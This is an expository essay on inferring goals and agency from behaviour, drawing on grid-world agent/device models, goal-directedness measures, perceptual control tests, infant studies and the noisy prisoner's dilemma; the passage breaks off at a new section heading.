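Behaviour can justify attributing a goal to a system without showing that the system has any awareness or understanding. Kagan and colleagues discuss people with a form of blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex and respond to things they are not aware of seeing. Someone watching such a person might correctly work out what a movement was for but wrongly assume that the person had consciously seen its target. Behaviour also doesn't settle whether a system matters morally. Kagan and colleagues think that this requires conscious agency, and that even a Class III system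 might have none.

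## A triangle in a grid world: calculating the probability of an agent

If talk of goals is justified when it predicts behaviour better than the alternatives do, an observer should be able to calculate how much better. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) does this for a yellow triangle in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. The researchers steered it along various paths, and for each path a program calculated the probability that the triangle was an agent and not a "device", their word for something that responds mechanically to its inputs. Inverse planning infers which goal an actor has, but this program also had to infer whether the triangle had a goal at all.

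### Scoring the two explanations

A device in this grid follows a rule that can depend only on the triangle's last move and what is in the square it is facing. That square may be empty or hold a wall or one of the four balloons, so there are 24 possible situations. A rule might include "if you last moved up and now face a wall, go left". There are about 280 trillion possible rules, even if we count only those that always give the same move in the same situation.

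The program doesn't have to guess the right rule, because it averages over all of them, unreliable ones included. In effect it learns the rule as it watches. If the triangle has been in a situation $n$ times before and made a certain move on $k$ of them, the device explanation gives that move a probability of

$$\frac{k+1}{n+4}$$

The first time a situation comes up, every move therefore has a probability of 1/4. After five identical choices in that situation, the same move has a probability of 2/3.

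An agent wants to reach one of the balloons, and each balloon is equally likely at the start. For each balloon, the program works out which moves from each square are best. The agent usually makes one of these but makes a mistake with probability ε. If $m$ of the four moves are best, then

$$P(\text{move}) = \begin{cases} (1-\varepsilon)/m & \text{if it is one of the best moves} \\ \varepsilon/(4-m) & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

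The agent's error rate, ε, is unknown, so the program averages over every value from 0 to 1, and then over the four balloons. It gives "agent" and "device" equal prior probabilities, so by Bayes' rule the odds of an agent are the likelihood ratio.

Any particular path is very improbable under either explanation, so the researchers report the negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. A lower score means a better fit, and the difference between the two scores is the evidence, in nats, for the explanation with the lower score.

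| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goes in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, by 19.5 nats |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, by 25.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, by 6.9 |
| Reaches the blue balloon clumsily in 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, by 11.5 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by 2.5 |

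The straight path had a probability of about 1 in 82,000 if the triangle was an agent and 1 in 77 million if it was a device. Seeing this path therefore multiplies the odds that the triangle is an agent by about 940, so an observer who started at even odds would be 99.9% sure of an agent. An observer who thought only 1% of such triangles were agents would end up about 90% sure.

Surprisingly, the clumsy route is stronger evidence of an agent than the straight one, with odds of nearly 100,000 to 1. The shortest way to the blue balloon took 36 steps, so between 15 and 30 of the triangle's 66 steps must have been mistakes. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the poor route. A long journey to such a place is hard to explain unless the traveller was heading there, even if it made many mistakes.

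The device explanation did well on the circles because a loop of four squares involves only four situations, which left little to learn. By the formula above, 25 steps around the loop should score about 18 nats, close to the reported figure. The program considered only four goals, all of them balloons, so the 25.5 nats for the wall-following path is evidence against an interest in balloons. It is not evidence against other purposes, such as the wish to avoid walls that a viewer might see in that path.

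### An agent that changes its mind

On one path the triangle set off towards one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. No single target balloon explains this path well. The agent explanation scored 92.14 and the device explanation 64.49 (lower is better), which is overwhelming evidence for a device.

The researchers then allowed the agent to change goals. At step $t$, it had a probability of $1/(t+1)$ of switching, so switches became rarer as the path went on. For the same path, the agent's score fell to 30.30, and the evidence now favoured an agent by 34 nats. An observer who had considered only agents with fixed goals would have been almost certain, wrongly, that the triangle had no purpose.

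A more flexible explanation usually gives any one path a lower probability, because it spreads its probability over more possible paths. Here the reduction was small, and allowing switches made little difference on the other paths. The program also sometimes could not determine which balloon the triangle was after. It identified the green balloon with certainty only after the triangle had entered a particular corridor.

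### How clever a device can be

The verdicts depend on what devices and agents can do. This agent knows the whole grid, while the device senses one square and stores one move. A device with a map could find its way to a balloon, and the comparison would be quite different.

Orseau and colleagues also describe an ideal version in which devices can be any computer program, with a prior probability that halves for every extra bit of length. One of those programs contains a planner and a goal, so an observer can always redescribe an agent as a device that plans. The redescription adds only the bits needed to write down the planner. The evidence for "agent" over "device" can't exceed that fixed amount, however long the observer watches.

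One remedy is to penalise programs for running time as well as length, since planning takes a lot of computation. But if the agent explanation isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, everything may start to look like an agent. The researchers suggest correcting for this with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. No observation of the triangle could show which penalty is right. They accept this and call the result a subjective probability, which depends on what the observer knows and can compute.

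Their informal examples include the thermostat, which they treat as a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally short to state. Another is the go program AlphaGo, which includes a network that can play well without searching ahead, by reacting to the current position. Describing this network as a device would mean listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, but its description as an agent, "it wants to win", is very short.

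### The missing explanation: chance

The program calculated a 92% probability that the randomly moving triangle was a device, but it compared only two explanations, and neither was correct.

Under the third explanation, chance, each of the four moves always has a probability of 1/4, so every step scores ln 4, or 1.386 nats. The total for 100 steps is about 138.6, which is lower, and therefore better, than the scores for the device (141.6) and the agent (144.1). An observer who gave all three explanations equal priors would assign a probability of about 95% to chance, 5% to a device and less than 1% to an agent.

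The device and agent explanations allow for random behaviour, since a rule can be completely unreliable and an agent can make constant mistakes. The error rate that best fitted the random path was around 60%. But both explanations also assign probability to many orderly kinds of behaviour that didn't occur, which lowers their scores by 3.0 and 5.5 nats respectively.

On the clumsy route, chance scores 91.5, worse than the device's 83.5 and much worse than the agent's 72.0. On the circling path, it scores 34.7, which is better than the agent's 37.5 but far worse than the device's score. Adding chance as a third explanation therefore changes the verdict only for the random path, where the observer would otherwise have mistaken noise for a mechanism. Rosenblueth and colleagues sorted behaviour into purposeful and random, which left room for the opposite mistake of taking a mechanism for a purpose.

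An earlier test has the same weakness. Bonchek Dokow, Kaminka and Domshlak, in *Distinguishing Between Intentional and Unintentional Sequences of Actions*, measured the share of steps that took an actor further from the starting point. Someone heading somewhere should score close to 1, and someone wandering should score about 0.5. They tried the test on scripted versions of an experiment in which toddlers watched an adult pull a toy dumbbell apart. The successful action scored 1, two failed attempts scored 0.83 and 0.92, and random movements scored 0.54. But a stone rolling downhill would also score 1, and a person who fetched a book and came back would score about 0.5.

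They also had trouble finding out what people thought. In pilot work, they asked viewers of surveillance videos to rate how strongly a person's movements showed an intention. Some gave high ratings to a person who was apparently walking around aimlessly, because that person clearly intended to pass the time.

### Measuring a goal against chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness, a measure of how much a goal improves predictions of behaviour over random guessing.

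To calculate it, an observer needs to know what an agent with a given goal would do, including an agent that isn't very good at reaching it. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves that level, so that they assume as little as possible about the agent. This gives much the same formula as inverse planning, including the reliability number β. They then choose the β that predicts the behaviour best. If $N$ actions are available at each decision, the score is

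$$\max_{\beta}\ \text{average of} \sum_{\text{decisions}} \left[\ln P_\beta(\text{action}) - \ln \tfrac{1}{N}\right]$$

Suppose a mouse stands between two squares. Cheese appears on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is then "80% towards the cheese", and the score for each decision is

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.19 \text{ nats}$$

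A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two actions, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran to the right would also score 0 for the cheese, because the cheese is on the right only half the time. To score well, the mouse has to change direction when the cheese changes sides.

Because the score is in nats, an observer can also use it to work out how long to watch. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 over chance takes 4.6 nats, or about 24 decisions by the 80% mouse. The observer would need only 7 decisions by a perfect mouse, but about 230 by a mouse that chose the cheese 60% of the time. These figures assume that the observer knows the mouse's success rate beforehand. If the observer instead started by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, it would take about 35 decisions by the 80% mouse.

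A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this fits the idea of measuring how unlikely a result is to be an accident, since reliably missing the cheese by luck is as unlikely as reliably finding it. The score alone therefore shows that the cheese affects where the mouse goes, but not whether the mouse wants it. Giving a negative sign to behaviour that does worse than chance separates the two cases.

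An observer also can't always use the score to tell a means from an end. If a mouse's moves affect whether it gets the cheese only by determining which square it ends up in, its score for reaching squares is at least as high as its score for getting cheese. This helps an observer who can't wait for the final outcome, because an agent with a goal for next week will usually have to bring about something tomorrow that the observer can look for.

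### Easy goals and careless mistakes

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in one top corner and tries to reach the other without falling off the cliff between them. Wind sometimes blows the agent towards the edge.

One experiment made the goal easier by enlarging the target. The best possible behaviour scored 37.8 when the target was a single square but only 16.8 when it covered three, because more kinds of behaviour succeed when the target is large. A program also searched for the goal that best predicted the behaviour. The scores for the goals it found stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always went for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal described its behaviour better than the official one.

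Mistakes had a much larger effect. An agent that slipped about a tenth of the time scored only 2.4 for the official goal, although the program found another goal that scored 26.1. This is probably because the measure is based on the assumption that agents avoid serious errors more carefully than minor ones, whereas this agent was as likely to slip beside the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues' agents make mistakes regardless of how serious the consequences are, so their method would probably give this agent a more favourable result. An observer who wants to recognise an error-prone agent has to assume something about the kind of mistakes agents make.

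Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use a different baseline, a fixed rule picked at random. They ask how much more likely some behaviour would be if someone picked a random goal and pursued it well than if someone followed such a rule. This baseline is a kind of mechanism, although most familiar mechanisms, such as clocks, follow rules that are far from random. In small artificial worlds, their method gave higher ratings to behaviour that kept moving and passed through places with many exits.

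The choice of what to measure matters as much as the baseline. Any perfectly predictable behaviour gets the top score for the "goal" of performing exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would therefore not be very informative. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) instead compares a model's moves in a grid with the best available ones. An agent pursuing a goal that nobody thought to measure may score close to zero, so a low score is not evidence that the agent has no goal.

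### The same behaviour with opposite goals

All these methods assume that agents are at least roughly competent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour cannot justify this assumption. They split an agent into a goal and a planner, where the planner is whatever turns the goal into actions, with all its skills and biases. An observer sees only the actions, and many combinations of goal and planner produce the same ones. Take a mouse that always goes to the cheese:

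| What the mouse wants | How it chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Cheese | Takes the action that best serves its goal |
| To avoid cheese | Takes the action that worst serves its goal |
| Nothing | Goes to the cheese by reflex |
| To make exactly the movements it does make | Takes the action that best serves its goal |

Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains in terms of probability that if two theories always make the same predictions, no observation can change how likely one is relative to the other.

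Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simpler theory, as scientists normally do, doesn't work here either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a goal and planner together. Adding a little code that runs the planner on the goal turns any such program into a description of the behaviour. A little more code turns that description into one that explains the behaviour as a reflex, or as a wish to make exactly those movements, so these odd explanations are always among the simplest. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes very little code, which makes "wants cheese and is good at getting it" and "hates cheese and is terrible at avoiding it" about equally simple.

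The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the right answer happens to be very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a sensible account of a human being is a good deal longer than the odd ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people's preferences would have to include how much of each price was a mistake, which a list of what they paid would leave out.

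This is a serious problem for anyone trying to find out what an agent wants, especially if they plan to act on the answer. Giving the cheese-hating mouse more cheese would make things worse. The problem matters less for deciding whether there is a purpose at all. The shortest program for the mouse's "reflex" may well compute where the mouse goes by searching for a route to the cheese. If so, mentioning the cheese still makes the behaviour easier to describe and predict, whether the mouse wants it or is failing to escape it.

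People often agree about each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that we did not get these assumptions from observation alone. It seems safe to assume that a mouse wants food, since mice that ran away from food would have starved. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that we can infer people's goals from evolution in the same way, because people's goals certainly differ from evolution's.

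Observers have even more freedom when they can choose an agent's beliefs as well as its goals. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that every system, however it behaves, has at least one interpretation on which it acts as well as possible given its beliefs and goal. Some of these interpretations are trivial, since any behaviour is ideal for something that believes its actions make no difference. A deterministic system always has an interpretation on which its behaviour is the only ideal one, but other interpretations will usually fit it too. McGregor and colleagues regard the observer's freedom to choose between interpretations as a strength of their theory, but it also means that finding *some* goal that fits is no evidence of an agent.

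### Does the score measure anything real?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They object that if the grid has no cheese, every path is equally good for finding it, so a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one that wanders at random. The same is true of a stone that wants cheese but can't move, and of a mouse that wants to reach a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes. They think the definition therefore makes everything goal-directed towards whatever it can't affect.

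In all three cases, though, the score is zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove that it must be zero whenever an agent has no influence over the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this proof may not cover the black hole, because the mouse's choices do lead to different states, even though those states are equally good. But if every choice is equally good, the goal gives no reason to predict one over another, so the score is still zero. They also object that zero is the highest possible score in such cases, which makes all behaviour equally and maximally goal-directed. This is true, but it isn't a problem if the score measures evidence, because watching a mouse in a grid without cheese tells us nothing about whether it likes cheese.

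Their next example has two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be impractical outside small problems. But an observer who wants to know only about the second mouse can record how the first one behaves and treat it as part of the surroundings, like the wind by the cliff. The result would hold only as long as the first mouse kept behaving that way.

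Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's internal weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than guessing. They infer that a system can store the same goal in too many ways for anyone to identify it from the weights, though they admit the classifier may have been at fault. The experiment provides little evidence about behaviour. The two tasks used different data, so someone who fed the networks a few examples could probably have told them apart.

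Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and the observer's model of it, not a property of the system. Orseau and colleagues would agree with much of this, since they subtitled their paper "A Relative Definition of Agency". But Rajcic and Søgaard go too far when they add that anyone who probes for intentional behaviour will of course find it. The circling triangle was classified as a device, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. Once an observer has chosen the goals to consider and the alternatives to compare them with, the behaviour determines the answer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly defends the measure by arguing that it makes the observer's interpretation explicit. The paper concedes that a high score shows only that behaviour fits some goal, not that the goal is the agent's own.

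Some philosophers have tried to treat goal-directedness as a property of the system itself, independent of any observer. Such a theory probably has to say what the system would do in different circumstances. Tugby writes in *The property of goal-directedness* that it has proved difficult to state one that avoids circularity, triviality and counterexamples.

The objection that seems hardest to answer is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese right now or just something to eat. Rajcic and Søgaard think these possibilities are endless, and that no measure can sort them out unless someone first defines each goal precisely. Many of the distinctions make no practical difference, and an observer can be sure the mouse is after something without settling them all. Others do matter, and the mouse's path may not show which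 goal it has. In a grid where the cheese is the only yellow thing, a mouse that searches for cheese and a mouse that searches for anything yellow will make the same moves.

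## Testing a suspected agent by interfering with it

If an observer puts a yellow sponge in the grid, only the mouse that searches for anything yellow should go to it, while the mouse that wants cheese should ignore it. The observer could not have told them apart by watching the original grid for longer.

*Doing Research on Purpose* (Marken, 2014) gives the example of a fugitive who keeps seeing the same car in her rear-view mirror. Its driver may be tailing her or just going the same way, and the car would look the same in either case. So she makes some turns at random. Suppose she rolls a die at each junction to choose between left, right and straight on. A driver with a separate destination would match her at five junctions in a row only about once in 243 times, whatever route that driver had planned, because the die rolls don't depend on it. If she had kept to her own route, she would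 have had to guess how likely an innocent driver was to take it too, and on a main road that could be very likely.

### Pushing on what the suspect keeps steady

Marken, an experimental psychologist, uses the fugitive to introduce the test for the controlled variable, which comes from the control theorist William Powers. On Powers's theory, to act on purpose is to keep something one perceives close to a preferred state despite disturbances, much as a thermostat does with temperature. For a driver who is tailing someone, it is the distance to the car in front. The test has five steps:

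1. Guess which quantity the suspect is keeping steady.
2. Push on it in ways that would change it if nothing opposed the push.
3. Measure how much it really changes.
4. If it changes about as much as expected, drop the guess and try another.
5. If none of the pushes has its expected effect, the suspect is controlling that quantity.

Suppose a person moves a dot along a line by hand while a computer also pushes it about. The dot's position is the sum of the person's output and the computer's disturbance, and each of these has a standard deviation of 10 pixels. If the person pays no attention to the dot, the two are independent, and the position should have a standard deviation of

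$$\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} \approx 14 \text{ pixels}$$

If the position varies by only 2 pixels, something is opposing the pushes. The position is the sum of the hand's output and the computer's disturbance, and for it to vary so little, the correlation between the two has to be about −0.98. The hand is therefore cancelling nearly everything the computer does. Someone who saw only the dot would miss this, because a dot that hardly moves looks like one that nobody is steering.

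Marken's *The Test for the Controlled Variable* presents a "mind reading" program that uses the same idea to identify which of three cartoon characters a person is steering. The player secretly picks one and tries to steer it clear of a stream of doughnuts. The player's hand moves all three characters at once, and the computer adds a different, slowly changing disturbance to each. All three wander around the screen, but the player can cancel the disturbance to only one of them. The program continuously calculates the correlation between each character's movements and its own disturbance, and picks the character whose correlation is lowest.

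The steered character moves a good deal here because it has to dodge, so the program can't just look for the one that stays still. Suppose the player's intended path and the three disturbances are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 10. The steered character follows the intended path, so its correlation with its own disturbance is close to 0. The others receive the same hand movements, but these don't cancel their disturbances, so each has a correlation of about 0.58 with its own. The program works best with a practised player, because a clumsy one cancels less of the disturbance.

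Marken also steered a character himself while six people tried to identify it before the program did. Over 20 trials each, four of them did no better than chance (one in three), and the other two were right about 65% of the time. The program had an advantage because it knew the disturbances, which the observers couldn't see. Marken had also avoided moving his character along a recognisable path, such as a circle. Still, the results suggest that the look of a movement may reveal little to an observer who doesn't know what disturbances are acting on the mover.

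### Finding out which purpose it is

The test can also narrow down what a purpose is. Someone running to catch a ball clearly wants to catch it, but psychologists disagree about what the runner keeps steady on the way. One proposal was that runners move to make the ball appear to travel in a straight line. Shaffer and colleagues tested this on dogs chasing Frisbees, which swerve in flight. If the dogs had been keeping the apparent path straight, their running should have cancelled the swerves, but videos of the catches showed apparent paths that were far from straight.

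Marken thinks this rules out the proposal. Shaffer's group instead suggested a weaker version, in which the path consists of several straight pieces. This version is hard to refute because more pieces can be added after each failure, and enough short straight pieces will fit any curve. In a later experiment, pursuers tried to intercept toy helicopters that flew irregularly. A model that controlled how fast the target seemed to move accounted for 93% of the variation in the pursuers' movements, compared with 75% for a model that controlled its apparent acceleration. Marken had proposed the better model and helped run the experiment. He says more tests with other disturbances are needed.

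An observer may learn more by pushing the thing a suspected agent is acting on than by taking it away. If someone removes an egg that a greylag goose is rolling into her nest with her bill, she keeps drawing her neck in as if the egg were still there. The ethologists Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen concluded that the movement is a fixed pattern that runs to its end once begun. Marken thinks the goose is trying to keep the pressure of the egg centred on her bill, and keeps pulling because she can no longer feel it. He points out that people do something similar if they are keeping a cursor on a target and the computer secretly disconnects the mouse. Both explanations fit what the goose does without an egg, so nudging the egg sideways would be a better test. A goose that was controlling the pressure would follow the egg, while a fixed movement would lose it.

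A suspected agent that doesn't resist interference may still have the purpose in question. In another of Marken's examples, a person does nothing when a companion becomes stand-offish. The person may not care how close the two are, or may have wanted some distance anyway. The companion could find out which by becoming friendlier and seeing whether the person backs away.

### Why a marble in a bowl is different

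A marble at the bottom of a bowl also seems to pass the test. If someone flicks it, it rolls back, so it strays much less than it would on a flat table.

A steady push is a better way to distinguish the marble from a person steering a dot. A finger can hold the marble partway up the side of the bowl indefinitely, whereas the person would push back harder until the dot was where they wanted it. An observer who accounts for the slope of the bowl in step 2 can predict the marble's movements correctly without assuming a purpose. But this doesn't set the marble apart, because someone who knew a torpedo's circuits well enough could predict its corrections too.

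William James suggested another kind of interference in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), in a passage that The Bactra Review reproduces. Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, as Romeo does towards Juliet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings stay pressed against it instead of going round its edge, whereas Romeo, blocked by a wall, soon climbs it or finds another way to Juliet. James concludes that Romeo has a fixed end and changes his path as often as he needs to reach it, while the filings follow a fixed path that may or may not lead to the magnet.

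James also compares air bubbles with a frog, both rising through water towards an upturned jar that blocks the surface. The bubbles stay under the jar. The frog explores, swims back down and comes up outside the rim. This is better evidence of purpose than a simple detour, because the frog has to move away from the air to reach it, whereas a marble never rolls uphill to get past a ridge.

Putting an obstacle in the way doesn't always reveal whether something has a purpose. A stream flows round a boulder, and behind a dam it rises until it spills over the top, which looks rather like Romeo climbing the wall. Water runs downhill and fills whatever holds it, which explains both cases without supposing that the stream is trying to reach the sea. An actor that can't get past an obstacle may still have a purpose but not know the way. A fly may buzz against a window next to an open door, though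 it is presumably trying to get out.

A thought experiment called the intentional agency experiment repeats James's test until the suspect runs out of options. Imagine that a small robot may want to reach a charger, and that it can leave the room by any of five doors. The observer has a causal model of the building and works out, for each door $a$, the probability of reaching the charger if the robot goes that way, written

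$$P(\text{charger} \mid \text{do}(a))$$

If the robot doesn't choose the door most likely to lead to the charger, the observer concludes that it isn't trying to reach the charger. If it does, the observer tells it that this door now leads nowhere and lets it choose again. The observer attributes a higher degree of agency to the robot with each round it passes. An ant can't be told that a route has closed, so the observer might instead block its route to some sugar and see whether it looks for another route.

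A robot that chose among the remaining doors at random would get all five in the right order once in 120 tries on average, so a perfect score gives about 4.8 nats of evidence against chance. It is much weaker evidence against a mechanical explanation, because a robot that always tries the doors from left to right will also score perfectly if the best doors happen to come in that order. The observer should therefore also rearrange the building so that a different door leads to the charger each time.

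The stopping rule seems too strict, since a robot that is trying to charge but has an old map will fail in the first round. The observer can relax the rule and accept choices that are nearly the best, but that assumes the robot is fairly competent, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can't justify this assumption. The observer must also decide what the options are. If floating in mid-air counts as one of a stone's options, a stone that falls seems to have chosen to fall. We say it had no choice because we know stones can't move themselves, but we didn't learn that from the experiment. A suspect that knows about the test can also choose a wrong door on purpose.

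### Two people feeling for each other

In the tests so far, the observer interferes and the suspect responds, but two people who are each trying to find out whether the other is there play both roles.

Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009), in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, studied this with ten pairs of blindfolded players in separate rooms. Lenay and Stewart (2012), in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions*, describe the experiment in detail. Each player used a computer mouse to move a small touch point, 4 pixels wide, along a line of 600 pixels whose ends joined to form a loop. Whenever the point met something, the player felt a tap on one finger. The tap was always the same, and there were three things that could cause it:

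- the partner's touch point, in which case both players felt a tap
- a fixed object
- a lure that stayed exactly 50 pixels from the partner's touch point and so copied all the partner's movements

When a player touched the lure, the partner felt nothing. The players knew there was a moving object, but not how it moved. They had to click whenever they thought they had met their partner.

| What the player met | Share of taps | Share of clicks | Clicks relative to taps |
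| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner | 52% | 66% | 1.26 |
| Lure | 15% | 23% | 1.51 |
| Fixed object | 33% | 11% | 0.33 |

The last column divides the share of clicks by the share of taps, so a figure above 1 means players clicked more readily than average. For each tap they felt, players were slightly more likely to click for the lure than for the partner, even though two-thirds of all clicks were for the partner. They clicked about four times as readily for a moving thing as for the fixed object, so they could tell that something was moving, but they couldn't tell whether it was the partner or the lure.

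In terms of Bayes' rule, the decision to click did not help the players tell the partner from the lure. Its likelihood ratio was 1.26 divided by 1.51, or about 0.8. The players did well because of the base rate, since they felt three and a half times as many taps from the partner as from the lure.

The players produced that base rate themselves by the way they searched, although neither could recognise the other by touch. A player who feels a tap usually turns back to find out what caused it. If the tap came from the partner, the partner has felt one too and also turns back, so the two keep crossing each other. If it came from the lure, the partner has felt nothing and carries on, taking the lure away.

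Lenay and Stewart found that players tended to click when they had felt several taps within two seconds from something they couldn't assign to one place. This rule is sensible because the fixed object stays put and the lure usually leaves. It fails when the partner is moving back and forth over something 50 pixels away, because the lure then moves back and forth over the player.

Lenay and Stewart contrast their result with accounts such as Dennett's, in which an outside observer decides whether to treat something as an agent. They argue that the players' contact with each other came before any such decision and produced most of the correct answers. That seems right about this game, but the crossing shows only that the other party responds to touch. A simple machine that turned back whenever it met something would presumably have held a player's attention just as well.

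In a second experiment, Lenay and Stewart gave each of the three things its own sound, such as a car horn or a bicycle bell, and asked 20 players to work out which sound belonged to which. The share who correctly identified their partner's sound rose from 65% in the first two-minute session to 85% in the fourth. By then the lure was replaying movements that the partner had made in an earlier session. So individual players can tell a partner from a lure if they can combine what they learn over many encounters. They couldn't do this in the first experiment because every tap felt the same, and they couldn't tell whether they had met the same thing again.

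### How infants judge an exchange

Psychologists call it contingency when one party's behaviour depends on what the other has just done, and infants notice it very early. *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution* (Tauzin and Gergely, 2021) describes a 1972 experiment in which two-month-olds could make a toy above the cot move by moving their heads. Once they discovered this, they moved their heads more and smiled and cooed at the toy. In later experiments, a faceless furry object beeped in reply to infants' sounds and movements. When it then turned to one side, the infants looked that way, as they might follow a person's gaze. They didn't do this if the object's beeps had been unrelated to what they did.

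An echo also depends completely on what came before it, so contingency can't be a perfect sign of an agent. Tauzin and Gergely compared three kinds of exchange, each shown to 48 ten-month-olds. Two drop-shaped figures on a screen took turns producing sequences of three sounds. In one version, each figure exactly repeated the other's sequence. In another, the reply shared nothing with it. In the third, the first sound of the reply always matched, the second matched half the time and the third never matched. One of the figures then appeared alone and turned towards one of two objects.

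Only infants who had heard the partly predictable exchange looked reliably longer at the object the figure had turned towards than at the other one. Tauzin and Gergely's explanation is that neither repetition nor random replies would help two agents coordinate or tell each other anything new. The players on the line relied on a similar mixture, clicking in response to something that kept coming back but that they couldn't fully predict.

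A simpler possible explanation is that this group was more alert when the figure turned, since, as Tauzin and Gergely note, infants generally pay most attention to moderately predictable events. The three groups also weren't tested together. Two came from an experiment Tauzin and Gergely published in 2019, and only the infants who heard random replies were new.

Beier and Carey found that even a well-timed exchange may not be enough for infants to treat an object as an agent. Infants of 12 and 13 months watched an experimenter interact with a furry brown box that flashed and made the same series of beeps in every version. After he had chatted to the box and smiled at its replies, the infants looked where it turned. They also did so after he had smiled and clapped his hands at it, but this result was weaker and disappeared under two other ways of scoring their looks. They didn't follow the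 box's turns after he had clapped two sticks together with a blank expression, whether he had looked at the box or at his hands.

Adults wrote descriptions of what they had seen, and Beier and Carey counted how many used words such as "looking" or "wanting" for a similar box without the fur.

| What the adults watched | Share who used such words |
| --- | --- |
| Experimenter talks, box replies | 11 of 19 (58%) |
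| Experimenter talks, box stays silent | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Box beeps, experimenter stays silent | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Experimenter claps sticks, box replies | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| A second strange object flashes, box replies | 2 of 17 (12%) |

Friendly behaviour towards the box had less effect when the box didn't answer, and answers had little effect without the friendly behaviour. The groups were small, and the adults knew that the box was a device, so some may have been playing along with the experimenter. But the sticks impressed viewers less than the conversation did, which suggests that they didn't treat every well-timed reply as the work of an agent.

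Infants seem less demanding when something responds to their own behaviour. They have responded socially to things that reacted to their kicks, head movements or gaze. Beier and Carey suggest that infants may use different mechanisms to judge the exchanges they take part in and the ones they watch. The evidence also differs, because an infant who kicks whenever she likes and gets an answer each time is in much the same position as the fugitive rolling her die, whereas one who watches two things take turns can't rule out that both are following a script.

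## A defection in a noisy prisoner's dilemma: accident or intention

An observer may know an agent is present and still be unsure whether it meant to do a particular thing. Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns a player more points in a single round, but two players who meet many times do better if both keep cooperating.

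In a noisy prisoner's dilemma, chance sometimes reverses the move a player intended. The points depend on the resulting move, which is also the only one the partner sees. A defection may therefore be hostile or accidental.

### How one accident spreads

Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for this game, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Suppose Ana and Ben both play it, and noise flips one of Ben's moves.

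| Round | Ana | Ben | Points for Ana and Ben |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 and 3 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects by accident | 0 and 5 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 and 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 and 5 |

The two players go on taking turns to punish each other, averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3. The next accident may restore cooperation, or it may leave both defecting until another accident occurs. In the long run, all four combinations of moves are equally common, so each player averages 2.25 points a round. Rarer accidents delay this decline but don't prevent it. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two players who chose every move by tossing a coin would do just as well.

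Wu and Axelrod (1995) describe three remedies in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. A generous player sometimes lets a defection pass. If Ana and Ben each ignored one defection in ten, an accident would set off nine retaliations on average. Ignoring one in three would reduce the average to two. A contrite player who has defected by accident does not respond to the punishment, so there is only one retaliation. The third remedy is a different strategy, called Pavlov or win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after scoring 3 or 5 and switches after scoring 0 or 1. If Ben defected by accident, both players would defect in the next round, score 1 each, and then switch back to cooperating.

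Generosity and Pavlov don't require a player to work out why the partner defected, but a partner can exploit a generous player, and Pavlov cooperates every other round with someone who always defects. Contrition requires players to know when noise has flipped their own moves, and they may not know this.

### Treating a departure as noise at first

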